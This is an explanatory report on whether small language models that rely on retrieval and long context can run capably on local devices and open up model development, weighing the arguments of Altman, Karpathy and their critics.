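# Small language models with long context and retrieval: can they bring capable AI to local devices and open up model development?

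## What it takes to run a language model and to build one

A language model is a computer program that predicts text. Given some words, it produces a likely next word, and by repeating this it can answer questions, write code or summarise a document. The best-known language models run in data centres, and people use them over the internet. Small language models can run on a phone or an ordinary laptop. They interest people who want AI to be cheaper, more private and less dependent on a few large companies.

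A small model may not be capable enough. One proposed solution is to let it look facts up instead of memorising them, and to let it read a lot of text at once. Judging this proposal requires some background on how models store information, how developers build them, and who pays for what.

A model's size is its number of parameters, or weights, which are the numbers inside it that are set during training. Most of them determine how strongly one simple processing unit influences another. There is no fixed cutoff between small and large models. *Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI* (2025) defines a small model as one that fits on a common consumer device and responds quickly enough to be practical for one user. In 2025, that included most models under 10 billion parameters. Lu, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Small Language Models*, set the limit at 5 billion because 7-billion-parameter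 models still ran mostly in the cloud at the time. They expected the limit to rise as devices gained memory. The rest of this report uses a limit of about 10 billion.

Models read and write in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A model's context window is the number of tokens it can read at once. The window has to hold the user's question, any documents that come with it, and the answer so far.

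### Three places an answer can come from

A language model may be able to say when Dante was born (about 1265) from its weights alone, because it can learn the link between the poet and the year while learning to predict training text about him. *Language Models as Knowledge Bases?* (Petroni, Rocktäschel and colleagues, 2019) tested this kind of recall with fill-in-the-blank sentences such as "Dante was born in ___". A model counted as knowing the fact if it could supply the missing word (Florence) with no text to consult. On a set of general-knowledge questions, BERT, a model with 340 million parameters, had the right word among its top ten guesses 57.1% of the time. Rewording a sentence could raise or lower the score, so the researchers treated their results as a lower bound on what the models had stored.

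Roberts, Raffel and Shazeer (2020), in *How Much Knowledge Can You Pack Into the Parameters*, trained models to answer whole questions, such as when Franklin D. Roosevelt was born, again without any text to consult. Larger models did better, which is a problem for anyone who wants a small one. Dante is also an easy case because his dates appear all over the web, unlike those of his great-great-grandfather Cacciaguida. Researchers call facts that rarely appear in training text long-tail knowledge.

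The system can instead look the answer up. Retrieval means fetching text or facts from outside the model and placing them in its context window. The indexed collection that the system searches is called its datastore. Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*, built an early version on Wikipedia. They cut the encyclopedia into 21 million passages of up to 100 words. One neural network turned each passage into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its content, and a second network did the same for the question. A search then found the passages whose vectors best matched the question's, and a language model with 400 million parameters took the question and those passages as input and wrote an answer.

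On Natural Questions, a standard set of factual questions, this system gave exactly the right answer 44.5% of the time, compared with 34.5% for a model with 11 billion parameters that relied on its weights alone. The retriever had an advantage because earlier researchers had already trained it on questions from the same set. Lewis and colleagues also showed that they could update the system's knowledge without retraining by swapping in a newer index. The system still used knowledge stored in its weights, and it correctly answered 11.8% of the questions for which no retrieved passage contained the answer.

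Finally, the answer may be in the context window from the start. If the user pastes in a biography of Dante, the model only has to find the date in it. But a biography is long, and developers often train models on fairly short texts. Long-context extension methods let such models read much longer ones.

A retrieved passage also ends up in the context window, so the last two routes differ mainly in who chose the text. Surveys still tend to treat all three separately. *AI Meets Brain* (2025) calls them parametric memory, explicit external memory and working memory, and argues that the context window is better suited to immediate instructions than to storing knowledge long term. *Beyond the Parameters* (2026) makes nearly the same division, and adds that knowledge in the weights becomes outdated as the world changes.

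Dante's birth year also shows that finding the right text may not be enough to answer a question. Nobody knows the exact date, but scholars infer the year from the *Divine Comedy*, which opens with its narrator midway through life. A biblical lifespan is seventy years, so the narrator is thirty-five, and the journey takes place in 1300, which points to 1265. A model given the poem but no biography would need to recall the seventy-year convention from its weights and then do the reasoning. A large part of the disagreement over small models is about how much of this background knowledge a model must store in its weights.

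### From raw text to a working model

Pretraining comes first and usually costs the most. Developers collect an enormous amount of text and have the model predict it, and an algorithm slightly adjusts the weights whenever the prediction is off. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) says this stage takes weeks or months for general-purpose models and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Developers measure the computation in FLOP, each of which is a single arithmetic operation. The result is a base model, which continues text fluently but does not reliably do what a user asks.

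Post-training makes the base model useful. It includes fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller, more specific set of examples, such as questions paired with good answers. It also includes reinforcement learning, in which the model produces outputs and the training process rewards the better ones. The reward may reflect human preferences or an automatic check, such as whether the answer to a maths problem is correct.

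Pretraining can take far more computing time than the other stages. For the model described in *EngGPT2* (2026), pretraining took roughly 235,000 hours of chip time, while long-context training took about 2,000 hours and post-training about 4,000.

Distillation lets developers take a shortcut by building on existing models. They train a small "student" model to imitate the outputs of a larger "teacher". The Chinese company DeepSeek, for example, used text from its large reasoning model R1 to train a family of models that includes versions with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* mentions researchers who fine-tuned highly capable models on as few as 1,000 examples from leading systems. Distillation still depends on someone having built the teacher. It spreads existing abilities to cheaper models but cannot directly improve the best models.

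Running a finished model is called inference. The model generates its answer one token at a time, and each token requires another pass of computation through the weights. Some models generate intermediate reasoning before they answer, which often improves the result but requires more computation per use.

A developer pays for pretraining, post-training and distillation once for each version of a model, however many people use it. Inference takes computation every time the model is used. If the model runs in a data centre, the company that hosts it pays for the hardware and electricity and usually passes the cost on. If it runs on a phone, it drains the owner's battery. Retrieval involves both one-time and repeated work, since someone has to build the index in advance and the system has to search it for every question.

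Developers can improve a small model without making it larger by training it on more text, so that it costs more to train but no more to run. The Chinchilla law, a well-known rule of thumb, recommends about 20 tokens of training text for each parameter. In a later version of their study, *Demystifying Small Language Models for Edge Deployment*, Lu, Li and colleagues (2025) examined 68 small models and found that recent ones had gone far beyond this, typically to more than 1.5 trillion tokens. Alibaba trained one model of half a billion parameters on 12 trillion tokens, where the rule would suggest about 10 billion. This extra training makes more sense for a model that will run many times on weak hardware than it would if training were the only expense, because the developer pays for it only once.

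Other techniques reduce the memory or computation that inference needs. Quantization stores each weight in fewer bits, which saves memory but can reduce accuracy. A mixture-of-experts model saves computation by running only a few of its many sub-networks for each token, although the device normally still has to store all of them.

Long inputs use up memory mainly because of the KV cache. Most language models rely on attention, a mechanism that relates each token to the ones before it. To avoid processing the earlier text again at every step, the model stores intermediate results from it, called keys and values. In standard attention, this cache grows with every token. *Learning to Remember* (2026) classes it as short-term memory because it does not necessarily persist between sessions.

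### Running a model and building one

To run a language model, a person needs its weights, software and a device with enough memory, or an account with a company that has them. Anyone can download and run the weights of an open-weight model. Users of a closed model send requests to the developer's servers and never receive the weights. Developers do not always release the training data or code with open weights, so a person may be able to run a model but not reproduce it.

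Many people already have access to a small model without having looked for one. Lu and colleagues report that Chrome, Edge and Opera have built-in access to local models, and that recent Google and Samsung phones come with one called Gemini Nano. The owners of those phones can use the model but did not help make it.

Building can be divided into four levels of work. The lightest is connecting an existing model to one's own documents without changing the model's weights. For example, a clinic might index its treatment guidelines and have a downloaded model use them to answer staff questions. This takes a datastore, a search system and a model that can make good use of the search results.

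Fine-tuning changes the model's weights. It can teach a model a house style, a specialised task or a strict output format. *Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI* puts the work for a small model at a few GPU-hours (a GPU is the kind of chip most developers use for training), so a team could add or correct a behaviour overnight. LoRA, an even lighter method, trains a small set of additional weights and leaves the originals unchanged. App developers can already attach these added weights to the model in Google's and Samsung's phones. A fine-tuned model inherits most of what its base model learned, including the gaps.

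Pretraining a small model from scratch is a much bigger undertaking. The developer chooses the text the model learns from, the languages it covers and the design of the network. More than a handful of firms can still do this. The 68 models that Lu and colleagues collected came from 24 organisations, including Apple and Alibaba but also the research group EleutherAI and the university MBZUAI. Lu and colleagues found that the quality of the training text often mattered more than the quantity, which helps groups with modest budgets. These groups still have to process a great deal of text, however carefully they choose it.

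The last level is training a frontier model, one that competes with the most capable models in the world. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimates that developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. Very few organisations can afford that, but their work affects the other levels too, because the strongest teachers for distillation are frontier models.

### What "democratising AI" means

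Advocates of small models often say these models will democratise AI. *Democratising AI* (Seger and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes four aims that people have in mind when they use the phrase, and Seger explains each in plain terms in *What Do We Mean When We Talk About "AI Democratisation"?*. Democratising use means making AI cheaper and easier for a wide range of people to run. Democratising development means helping more people design and build it. Democratising benefits means sharing the wealth that AI generates (the 2023 paper calls this "profits"). Democratising governance means giving more people influence over decisions about who may use, develop and share AI, and how.

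These aims can conflict. Seger gives the example of Stability AI, which let anyone download and modify its image generator, Stable Diffusion, partly, it said, because it distrusted centralised control. The release widened both use and development. But one company had decided for everyone to release a tool that people can also use to fake damaging images of real people, so it is hard to call the decision a gain for democratic governance. If the public preferred to restrict a certain kind of AI system, democratic governance might even require narrowing access to it.

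Democratising AI can mean letting more people use models or letting more people develop them, and writers on small models do not always distinguish the two. Building a model into a phone, for example, does a lot to widen use but very little to open up development. Lu and colleagues state their vision as to "democratize access to machine intelligence", which concerns use. *Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI* lists democratisation among the advantages of small models in the other sense, that more individuals and organisations could help develop them.

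*AI Narrative Breakdown. A Critical Assessment of Power and Promise* (2026) takes a harsher view. It argues that "democratization" usually means broad access for businesses, with users leasing a service that its owner still controls. It allows that real democratisation might be possible for small, highly specialised systems with little data, but calls it illusory for large language models because they take so much effort to design and produce. Small language models fall somewhere between the two. They are general-purpose, and many are distilled from large models. But anyone who downloads an open-weight model can keep, alter and run it without asking the developer each time, which is more control than a lease gives. Far more people can therefore connect a model to documents or fine-tune it, but they still depend on whoever pretrained it.

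## The case for a small model that looks facts up

Sam Altman and Andrej Karpathy, two founders of OpenAI, have made the best-known versions of this proposal. Altman runs the company, and Karpathy is a researcher who has since left it. They describe much the same system, though Altman focuses on what should surround the model and Karpathy on what to take out of it.

### What Altman and Karpathy want

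In June 2025, Altman described his ideal model at Snowflake Summit, a data-industry conference, as "a very tiny model that has superhuman reasoning capabilities", according to Constellation Research's *OpenAI's enterprise business surging, says Altman*. It would run extremely fast, with a trillion tokens of context and every tool imaginable. Altman said it would then not matter whether the model itself contained the relevant knowledge. He called using a model as a database "sort of ridiculous" and expensive. He also said OpenAI was not about to ship anything like this.

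A trillion tokens is far more than a current model could hold in its context window. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, put the KV cache of a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model at about 320 kilobytes per token. At that rate, a trillion tokens would need 320 petabytes of memory, tens of millions of times what a phone has. A smaller model needs less memory per token, but a trillion tokens would still far exceed a phone's memory. For now, most of Altman's trillion tokens would have to stay in a datastore, and a search system would have to pick out the few thousand relevant ones.

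Karpathy was making a similar argument by July 2024. He wrote that models are so large because developers train them wastefully, in effect making them memorise the internet (quoted in Willison, 2024). This is hard to avoid because text that demonstrates thinking is also full of facts, and a model trained to predict it learns both. Karpathy expected models to grow before they could shrink, since developers would need large models to rewrite the training text into a better form. He thought a model the size of GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019 with at most 1.5 billion parameters, could eventually be strong by 2024 standards, even if it did not retain all of its chemistry.

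Karpathy later called this kind of model a "cognitive core". Blockchain.News' *The Race for LLM Cognitive Core* summarises his post of 27 June 2025, in which he imagined a model of a few billion parameters that runs all the time, by default, on every personal computer. It would give up as much encyclopedic knowledge as possible in return for ability. In his example, the model would be unable to give the date William the Conqueror's reign ended, but it would vaguely recognise the name and could look the date up.

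Karpathy explained his reasons to Patel that October. In his view, pretraining fills a model with knowledge and also builds the machinery for solving problems. He wanted to keep the machinery and remove much of the knowledge, which he suspected was doing harm. He said models rely on what they remember and so do badly on problems unlike anything on the internet, whereas people are bad at memorising and so have to look for general patterns. He guessed that a very good core, with the machinery but much less of the knowledge, might need only a billion parameters, although he was imagining talking to one 20 years from now.

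He said the model should keep a basic curriculum and leave out the esoteric facts, because a model that had to look everything up could not think in its head. He also expected developers to distil the core from a much better model.

Both men have since qualified the idea without withdrawing it. In October 2025, the economist Tyler Cowen asked Altman, in the Conversations with Tyler episode *Sam Altman on Trust, Persuasion, and the Future of Intelligence*, whether superintelligence might not need much computing power. Altman replied that he was sure developers could make incredibly smart models with much less of it, but that people would always find uses for more. He has also talked about a consumer device that could "someday" run a model as capable as GPT-5 or GPT-6 entirely locally. Siegler, in *OpenAI's Local AI Device Dreams*, took that remark as a hint about the company's hardware plans.

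Karpathy told the *No Priors* podcast in early 2026 that he expected much smaller models that keep the cognitive core and specialise in particular tasks. According to a transcript on Versolexis, he admitted there had not been many so far. One reason he gave was that the big labs do not know what their users will ask, so they build a single model for everything. In May 2026 he joined Anthropic's pretraining team, which Axios' *OpenAI co-founder Andrej Karpathy joins Anthropic* (2026) describes as responsible for the "massive training runs" behind the company's Claude models.

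### Earlier models that looked things up

Researchers had been moving facts out of the weights for years before this. In 2019, Urvashi Khandelwal and colleagues introduced kNN-LM, which added a memory to a trained language model without training it further. They ran the model over a large body of text and stored its internal state at every position, together with the word that came next. To predict a word, the system found the stored states most similar to the current one and combined the words that followed them with the model's own prediction. A model trained on 100 million tokens of Wikipedia, with 3 billion tokens to search, predicted text better than a model trained on all 3 billion.

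Kelvin Guu and colleagues at Google made search part of pretraining in 2020. Their system, REALM, learned to fill in missing words using passages it retrieved from Wikipedia, and its training favoured searches that made the right word more likely. The same year, Lewis and colleagues built a system that used retrieved passages to write whole answers, and they named the approach retrieval-augmented generation (RAG).

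Later retrieval systems matched or beat much larger models on some tests. RETRO, which Sebastian Borgeaud and colleagues at DeepMind released in 2021, searched a datastore of 2 trillion tokens. It had 7.5 billion parameters and predicted text about as well as the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. In 2022, Gautier Izacard and colleagues at Meta released Atlas, which had 11 billion parameters. After training on only 64 example questions, it correctly answered 42% of the questions in the Natural Questions benchmark, about three percentage points more than a Google model with 540 billion parameters.

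These experiments are good evidence that search can make up for a model's small size when the task is to predict text or recall facts. They are much weaker evidence about reasoning, which the tests barely measured. The datastores were also large. At about four bytes per token, the text in RETRO's would take up 8 terabytes before indexing, which is too much for a phone or most laptops.

### The argument in steps

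The proposal can be stated as six premises, although neither Altman nor Karpathy set it out as a formal argument. Each premise ends with a bracketed reference to the later section that tests it.

1. Much of a large model's size goes towards storing facts. (Which knowledge a model must hold in its weights)
2. A model can learn to fetch those facts instead. (Training small models to look facts up)
3. What remains, including language, reasoning and some basic knowledge, fits in a small model. (The case for large models and the doubt about wider access; Which knowledge a model must hold in its weights)
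4. A small model can make good use of the text it fetches, even when there is a lot of it. (How well small models use long inputs and retrieved text)
5. Such a model can run on a phone or laptop, and is good enough that people would want to run it there. (What phones and personal computers can run; How local models compare with the best hosted models)
6. Such a model is cheap enough for many more people to build. (What it costs to build a model and who can pay)

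If all six premises are true, small models with retrieval and long context could both bring capable AI to local devices and open up its development. If some are false, part of this conclusion can still hold. For example, if small models were expensive to build, people could still run them at home, but only a few companies would make them.

The proposal depends most on the premise that reasoning fits in a small model. The best evidence for this is how quickly small models have improved. Goedecke's *Can small AI models think as well as large ones?* compares the original GPT-3 with a Gemma model from Google that is 58 times smaller. GPT-3 scored about 44% on MMLU, a test that mixes general knowledge with language and mathematics, and the Gemma model scored about 65%. Some of the improvement comes from distillation, in which a small model learns from a teacher model. Ordinary training text shows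 a model only which word came next, but a teacher model can show it how likely every possible next word was, which gives it much more to learn from. The comparison shows that GPT-3 was larger than it needed to be, but not how much further models can shrink. It also does not isolate reasoning, because MMLU tests factual knowledge too.

Karpathy's main argument for having models read facts rather than remember them is that the weights hold only a "hazy recollection" of the training text, while the context window works more like a person's working memory. He said a model asked about a book will often give a roughly right answer, but will do much better with the relevant chapter in its context window. According to Patel, the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model trained on about 15 trillion tokens, so its weights have room for roughly 0.07 bits per training token, while the KV cache uses about 35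 million times as much for each token the model reads. This difference makes it plausible that models recall text in the window more accurately, but it does not guarantee that a small model will find the right sentence there.

### How much room facts take up

How much space removing facts saves depends on how many facts a parameter can hold. Zeyuan Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li measured this by training models of various sizes on biographies of invented people, with details such as a birth date, a university and an employer. They picked the details at random, so they knew exactly how many bits of information the biographies contained. One bit is enough to choose between two equally likely options, and ten bits are enough to choose among 1,024. Allen-Zhu and Li then used each model's prediction errors to calculate how many bits it had learned. Models that had seen each fact 1,000 times stored about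 2 bits per parameter, and those that had seen each fact 100 times stored about 1 bit.

John Morris and colleagues measured raw capacity in *How much do language models memorize?* (2025). They trained models on random strings, which contain no patterns, so a model can only learn to predict them by memorising them. They increased the amount of data until the models could memorise no more, and calculated how much the trained models would help someone compress the strings. The limit was about 3.6 bits per parameter. Allen-Zhu and Li's lower figure is probably the better guide here, because they measured facts in ordinary sentences.

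Suppose a datastore contains 240 million facts and each takes 30 bits to record, for a total of 7.2 billion bits. A model that stores 2 bits per parameter would need 3.6 billion parameters to memorise them all. It would need 33 billion parameters to memorise 2.2 billion facts.

| Number of facts | Information at 30 bits per fact | Parameters needed at 2 bits each | Parameters needed at 3.6 bits each |
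|---|---|---|---|
| 240 million | 7.2 billion bits (0.9 gigabytes) | 3.6 billion | 2 billion |
| 2.2 billion | 66 billion bits (8.3 gigabytes) | 33 billion | 18 billion |

On these figures, the smaller collection would fill a model of the size Karpathy has in mind and leave no room for language or reasoning. The larger one would not fit in any small model. Either could fit on a laptop's disk, although a real datastore would need more space than the table shows because it also includes an index. Disk space is also cheaper than the working memory that a model's weights occupy while it runs.

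The 30-bit figure is an assumption, and the results scale in proportion to it. A birth date in the last two centuries takes only about 16 bits, but the model also has to store whose birth date it is. The calculation also treats the facts as unrelated. A model that has learned that Florence is in Tuscany and Tuscany is in Italy may not need to store separately that Florence is in Italy, so the requirement could be lower. It could also be higher, because the 2-bit figure assumes 1,000 exposures to each fact. Long-tail facts appear far less often, and at 100 exposures the parameter counts would double.

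By the same arithmetic, a model with a trillion parameters, about the size Karpathy gives for the best current ones, could hold about 67 billion facts at 2 bits per parameter. That is 30 times as many as the larger datastore holds, so simple facts of this kind seem unlikely to account for most of the model's size. Karpathy argues that most of the internet is junk, such as stock tickers, and that large models use most of their capacity to compress it. If he is right, better training text would save more space than retrieval. But some of the capacity may support abilities that a model can't look up.

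### Recall from weights and recall through a tool

Sam Houliston and colleagues proved in 2025 that looking facts up has an advantage that better training cannot remove. They compared a model that recalls facts from its weights with one that queries a database.

The limit on recall from weights comes from counting. Suppose a model must be able to learn any collection of *N* facts, each of which has *V* possible values. There are *V* to the power *N* such collections, and the model needs a different setting of its weights for each. A model with *P* parameters of *b* bits each has at most 2 to the power *bP* settings. It follows that

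*P* ≥ *N* × log₂(*V*) / *b*

For example, if a million people each come from one of 1,024 towns, recording their birthplaces takes 10 million bits. A model with 16-bit weights would need at least 625,000 parameters to store them, and twice as many for twice as many people. Real models would need more, because they learn far less than 16 bits per parameter in training. At 2 bits per parameter, they would need 5 million parameters.

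Houliston and colleagues then showed how to construct a model that uses a tool. It identifies the person and the kind of fact in the question, writes a query in a fixed format and copies out the result. Its size depends on how many kinds of fact there are, such as birthplace or employer, but the database can cover any number of people without a larger model. *T1* (2025) reaches a similar result for arithmetic. A model that checks sums without a calculator has to memorise a table that grows with the cube of the range of numbers, while a model with a calculator doesn't need to memorise the table.

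The theorem covers only a simple kind of recall. It assumes that the database is complete and correct, and that the question makes clear what to look up. It leaves out the time and energy that each query takes, as well as any reasoning about the results. It proves that suitable weights exist but does not guarantee that training will find them, although Houliston and colleagues did train small models that learned to use the tool.

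Knowing what to look up can itself take knowledge. *KARLA* (Crespin, Suchanek and Holzenberger, 2026) describes a system in which a language model queries a database as it writes. It gives the example that population is an obvious thing to look up about Paris, but it is harder to tell what to look up about 9-hydroxyrisperidone, a compound related to an antipsychotic drug. Names can also be ambiguous, so the system uses a second model, with 1.7 billion parameters, to work out which database entry a name refers to. The smallest model trained to write the text and queries has only 0.6 billion, so a fair estimate of the system's size has to include both. *Co-LMLM* (Feldman, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) goes further in separating facts from weights, by pretraining models to copy knowledge from a database instead of memorising it.

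### Corrections, privacy and offline use

Facts stored outside the model are also easier to correct. In the system Crespin and colleagues built, someone can edit a database entry and the model will use the new value immediately. The system also marks which words came from the database, so a reader can check them against a specific entry. But if the database has no answer, the model relies on its weights, where errors are harder to find and fix.

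Local models can also keep personal data private. Laura Chambers, Mozilla's chief executive, told Fortune (2025) that the Firefox browser runs several AI features, including translation and summaries, on the user's device so that the data never leaves it. Retrieval can weaken this protection. Searching files on a laptop is private, but a web search sends the query to another company, and the query can reveal a lot about the user. An owner who wants both privacy and a wide range of facts therefore has to keep a large datastore on the device.

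Offline use involves the same trade-off. A local model works on a plane or in a village with no signal, but offline it can only look up what someone has already downloaded. Siegler expects that even a device built around local AI would sometimes need a connection for current information.

The proposal looks most attractive when the text the model needs is already on the device. Goedecke's example is asking which email in an inbox is most important. A large model would run the question through weights that also store unrelated facts, such as the order of the kings of England, while a small model could read the emails without having stored those facts. If an email were about English history, Goedecke argues, looking up a short summary would be far more efficient than using a model that had learned the subject in advance. He would like small models to succeed, but doubts that reasoning can be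 separated so neatly from the facts it works on.

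## The case for large models and the doubt about wider access

Critics of the proposal make two independent objections. The first is that a small model may reason poorly however well it can search. The second is that even if cheaper AI reaches many more people, a few rich companies may remain far ahead, with everyone else relying on them.

### Reasoning without the facts

Karpathy wants to keep a model's problem-solving ability and remove most of its facts. Goedecke doubts that the two can be separated. People learn to reason from concrete examples, and they can apply a technique more generally only after using it many times. The technique may still depend on those examples, in which case a model stripped of them would lose it too. A medical student can learn in a minute that one disease sometimes explains several seemingly unrelated complaints, but must know many actual diseases to use the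 idea well. If models are similar, their reasoning ability may depend on relationships among a huge number of weights, including many that store trivia.

Goedecke also suspects that broad concepts take up a lot of room in a model. He points to research at Anthropic on patterns of activity inside models, in which a question about dogs activated only a "dog" pattern in a small model, while a large model also had recognisable patterns for "animal" and "pet". Broad concepts let a model apply what it has learned to new cases. If it groups ferrets with dogs as pets, it can apply a warning about dogs in hot cars to ferrets, which it might otherwise have to learn about separately.

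These worries would need different remedies. Developers can keep the most useful concrete examples in the training text if models need them, but better text will not be enough if models need more parameters.

*Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI* addresses a related objection that large models have a "semantic hub", which combines meaning across languages and subjects, and that small models lack the capacity for one. It argues that a hub mainly helps with complex inputs, and that software agents already break complex problems into simple steps. It adds that developers can fine-tune a small model for its task or let it reason for longer.

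This is a good argument for using small models for narrow, repetitive work. It is a weaker argument for using a small model for everything, because something still has to break the problem into steps, and that may be the hard part. The same paper recommends calling a large model when a task needs general reasoning. Developers can fine-tune large models too, and extra reasoning cannot recover a fact that a model never stored.

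Karpathy answers that large models can rewrite the training text so that small ones need to memorise less of it. Recent progress gives him some support. Patel pointed out to him that gpt-oss-20b, an OpenAI model with 20 billion parameters, is far better than the original GPT-4, which Patel said had more than a trillion. But at 2 bits per parameter and 30 bits per fact, 20 billion parameters could still hold more than a billion facts. The comparison therefore shows that models can shrink a great deal, but not that they can reason while storing few facts.

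### Knowing what to look up

A search tool helps only if the model uses it at the right time and with the right query. Hirsch (2000) similarly argued in *'You Can Always Look It Up' ... Or Can You?* that children need knowledge to look things up. For example, an encyclopedia entry that mentions planets around "another star" will puzzle a reader who does not know that the sun is a star. Drawing on studies of experts and novices, Hirsch argued that experts learn more from reference works, even though they have less left to learn. Hirsch was answering some educators who believed that schools could teach thinking skills and leave the facts to the internet, which is close to the case for a cognitive core.

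Part of Hirsch's explanation does not apply to language models. People can take in only three or four new items before they start to forget them, whereas a context window holds thousands of tokens. But a model still has to decide what to search for.

The model also has to decide when to search. According to *Confident Fools or Careful Searchers?* (2026), a system that searches for everything is slow and expensive and picks up irrelevant text, while one that searches too rarely gives fluent answers with no knowledge behind them. Karpathy told Patel that a good core "knows that it doesn't know". That would work if the model were asked for the date William the Conqueror's reign ended, because the question identifies the missing fact. Recognizing the gap is harder when the model already has a plausible answer and nothing suggests a better one.

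Medical diagnosis is often like this. The case report *Many pitfalls in diagnosis of acute intermittent porphyria* describes a 33-year-old man who had repeated attacks of severe abdominal pain, vomiting and constipation, with numbness in both legs. His doctors variously diagnosed appendicitis, kidney stones and a partly blocked intestine. They suspected porphyria, a rare inherited disease, only at the sixth attack, and urine and genetic tests then confirmed it. *A Four-Year Diagnostic Journey to Acute Intermittent Porphyria* (Rezwan and Dhinakharan, 2026) describes a young woman who had seizures and abdominal pain for four years. Her doctors decided the seizures were not epileptic and referred her to a psychiatric facility.

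Suppose a doctor had given the man's notes to a small model that had never learned about porphyria. The model might search for "severe abdominal pain and vomiting" and find pages about appendicitis, then search for "numb legs" and find pages about trapped nerves. Each result would fit the symptoms in its search, so the model could summarise accurate pages correctly and still miss the disease.

A model that had learned about porphyria could connect the pain with the numbness and then look up the right test. *A case report of acute intermittent porphyria leading to severe disability* mentions that a patient's urine may turn deep red in sunlight, so the model could also ask the man about this. He might never have mentioned it otherwise, and no search of his notes would have found it.

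Searching again may not help. *Keep It InMind* (2026), which concerns AI agents that search their own records, argues that more rounds of searching cannot help if every query starts from the same blind spot. *LiveBrowseComp* (2026) found that more than half of the queries from the web-searching agents it studied came from the model's own guesses rather than from leads in the pages it had retrieved. Those agents used large models, but if small models search the same way, removing facts from their weights would also leave them with fewer good guesses to check.

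Proponents have two good replies. One is that the model could put all the symptoms into a single query. Modern search systems compare meanings as well as words, so they could find a page that lists abdominal pain, constipation and numb legs even if the query didn't include "porphyria". The search system would then supply the connection that the model lacked. But real medical notes contain dozens of details, and working out which ones belong together is much of the diagnosis.

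The other reply is that a small model could store a brief hint about each rare disease and look up the rest. This fits Karpathy's idea of a basic curriculum, and the hints would take little space. If there are 10,000 rare diseases and the model needs 300 bits for the name and main signs of each, that comes to 3 million bits. At 2 bits per parameter, this is 1.5 million parameters, or 0.15% of a billion-parameter model. A hundred subjects of that size would take up 15%. But recognising signs in a messy set of notes is harder than storing a list of them, and developers would have to guess in advance which hints people will need.

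### Whether people would settle for a weaker model

Even a small model that reasons well might attract few users if a larger one reasons better. Goedecke recalls that people once expected GPT-3.5 on a phone to be transformative. Small models have since passed GPT-3.5, but he says they remain mostly toys or parts of larger systems. He compares this to the Jevons paradox, in which using a resource more efficiently leads people to consume more of it. As models become more capable, people think of harder tasks for them.

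In *No, local models will not win*, Goedecke says a laptop might run a model as strong as OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol within a year, but he expects that by then its owner will consider GPT-5.6 Sol too weak to be useful. He argues that people choose the strongest model they can afford because they get frustrated when a model gets confused or stalls.

He also denies that local models are cheaper. A chip in a data centre can load a model's weights once and use them to generate tokens for hundreds of people at almost the same cost as for one. A chip at home serves only one person, so most of its capacity goes unused. Data centres also have more efficient chips, and Goedecke estimates that running the same model at home takes about 30 times the resources. *Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI* accepts that centralised services may be cheaper for some uses and treats the question as open.

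Proponents of small models can answer that, for many tasks, extra capability eventually adds little. Once a model sorts email correctly, a more capable one cannot sort it much better. Some experienced people do choose local models. The programmer Gerganov (2026) wrote that he had used one with 27 billion parameters almost daily for small coding tasks, although that is well above the size limit used in this report. Goedecke himself expects some people to prefer local models because they want more control or have unreliable internet connections. He would not be surprised if, in five years, most AI use went through a small model on a phone or laptop that passed the hard work to a data centre.

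### More people catch up while the leaders move ahead

The access objection would apply even if small models worked very well. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) examines what happens as training becomes cheaper. Training gets cheaper because chips provide more computation per dollar and better methods need less computation. Training a program to classify a standard set of images with 93% accuracy cost more than $1,000 in 2017 but only $5 by 2021.

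Pilz and colleagues distinguish two effects of this progress. The access effect is that a given level of performance costs less, so more people can afford it. The performance effect is that the same amount of money buys better performance for everyone, including the leaders.

A rough example shows how these effects combine. *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) estimates that better software cuts the computation needed to train a model to a given capability about sixfold each year. Suppose one developer spends $10,000 on a training run and another spends $1 billion. Their budgets and chip prices stay constant, and both get the full sixfold gain each year.

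| Years from now | Cost of matching today's $1 billion model | What $10,000 buys, at today's efficiency | What $1 billion buys, at today's efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $1 billion | $10,000 | $1 billion |
| 1 | $167 million | $60,000 | $6 billion |
| 3 | $4.6 million | $2.2 million | $216 billion |
| 6 | $21,000 | $467 million | $47 trillion |
| 7 | $3,600 | $2.8 billion | $280 trillion |

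Between the sixth and seventh years, the small developer becomes able to train a model as capable as today's $1 billion model. That is an enormous gain in access, but the large developer has improved by the same factor, so its training run is still worth 100,000 times as much.

In practice, the leaders' budgets have grown too, which widens the gap. The small developer might also gain less than sixfold a year, because Ho and colleagues based their estimate on leading models and some training improvements work better at large scale. Pilz and colleagues add that leading companies increasingly keep their best methods secret and that some design their own chips. But a leader can release its model's weights, which spares others the cost of pretraining.

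### Whether the gap in ability closes

A model that takes 100,000 times as much computation to train is not 100,000 times as useful. Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, argue that diminishing returns will let developers with small, fixed budgets approach the best models. They start from a formula for loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text:

loss = 1.7 + 1070 × *C*^(−0.155)

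Here *C* is the training computation, adjusted for better methods. More computation can remove all of the error except the 1.7.

By this formula, the small developer above has about six times as much removable error as the large one. A sixfold annual gain in efficiency cuts each developer's removable error by about 24% a year, so the difference between them shrinks at the same rate. After seven years it is about a seventh of its original size, even though the large one still spends 100,000 times as much. Gundlach and colleagues also consider a leader whose spending grows 3.6-fold a year, starting level with a developer whose budget stays fixed. In that case the gap widens for a few years before it narrows.

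They acknowledge that the formula describes models learning to predict a fixed body of text, and they are unsure whether their argument applies to reinforcement learning, which can teach skills that go beyond imitating people. This is a serious limitation because reinforcement learning now plays a large part in training the best models.

Small differences in error can also matter a great deal. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) shows that the gap always closes eventually on a measure with an upper limit, such as the percentage of questions a model answers correctly, but may persist or grow on a measure without one. The team behind the paper includes all three of the earlier researchers.

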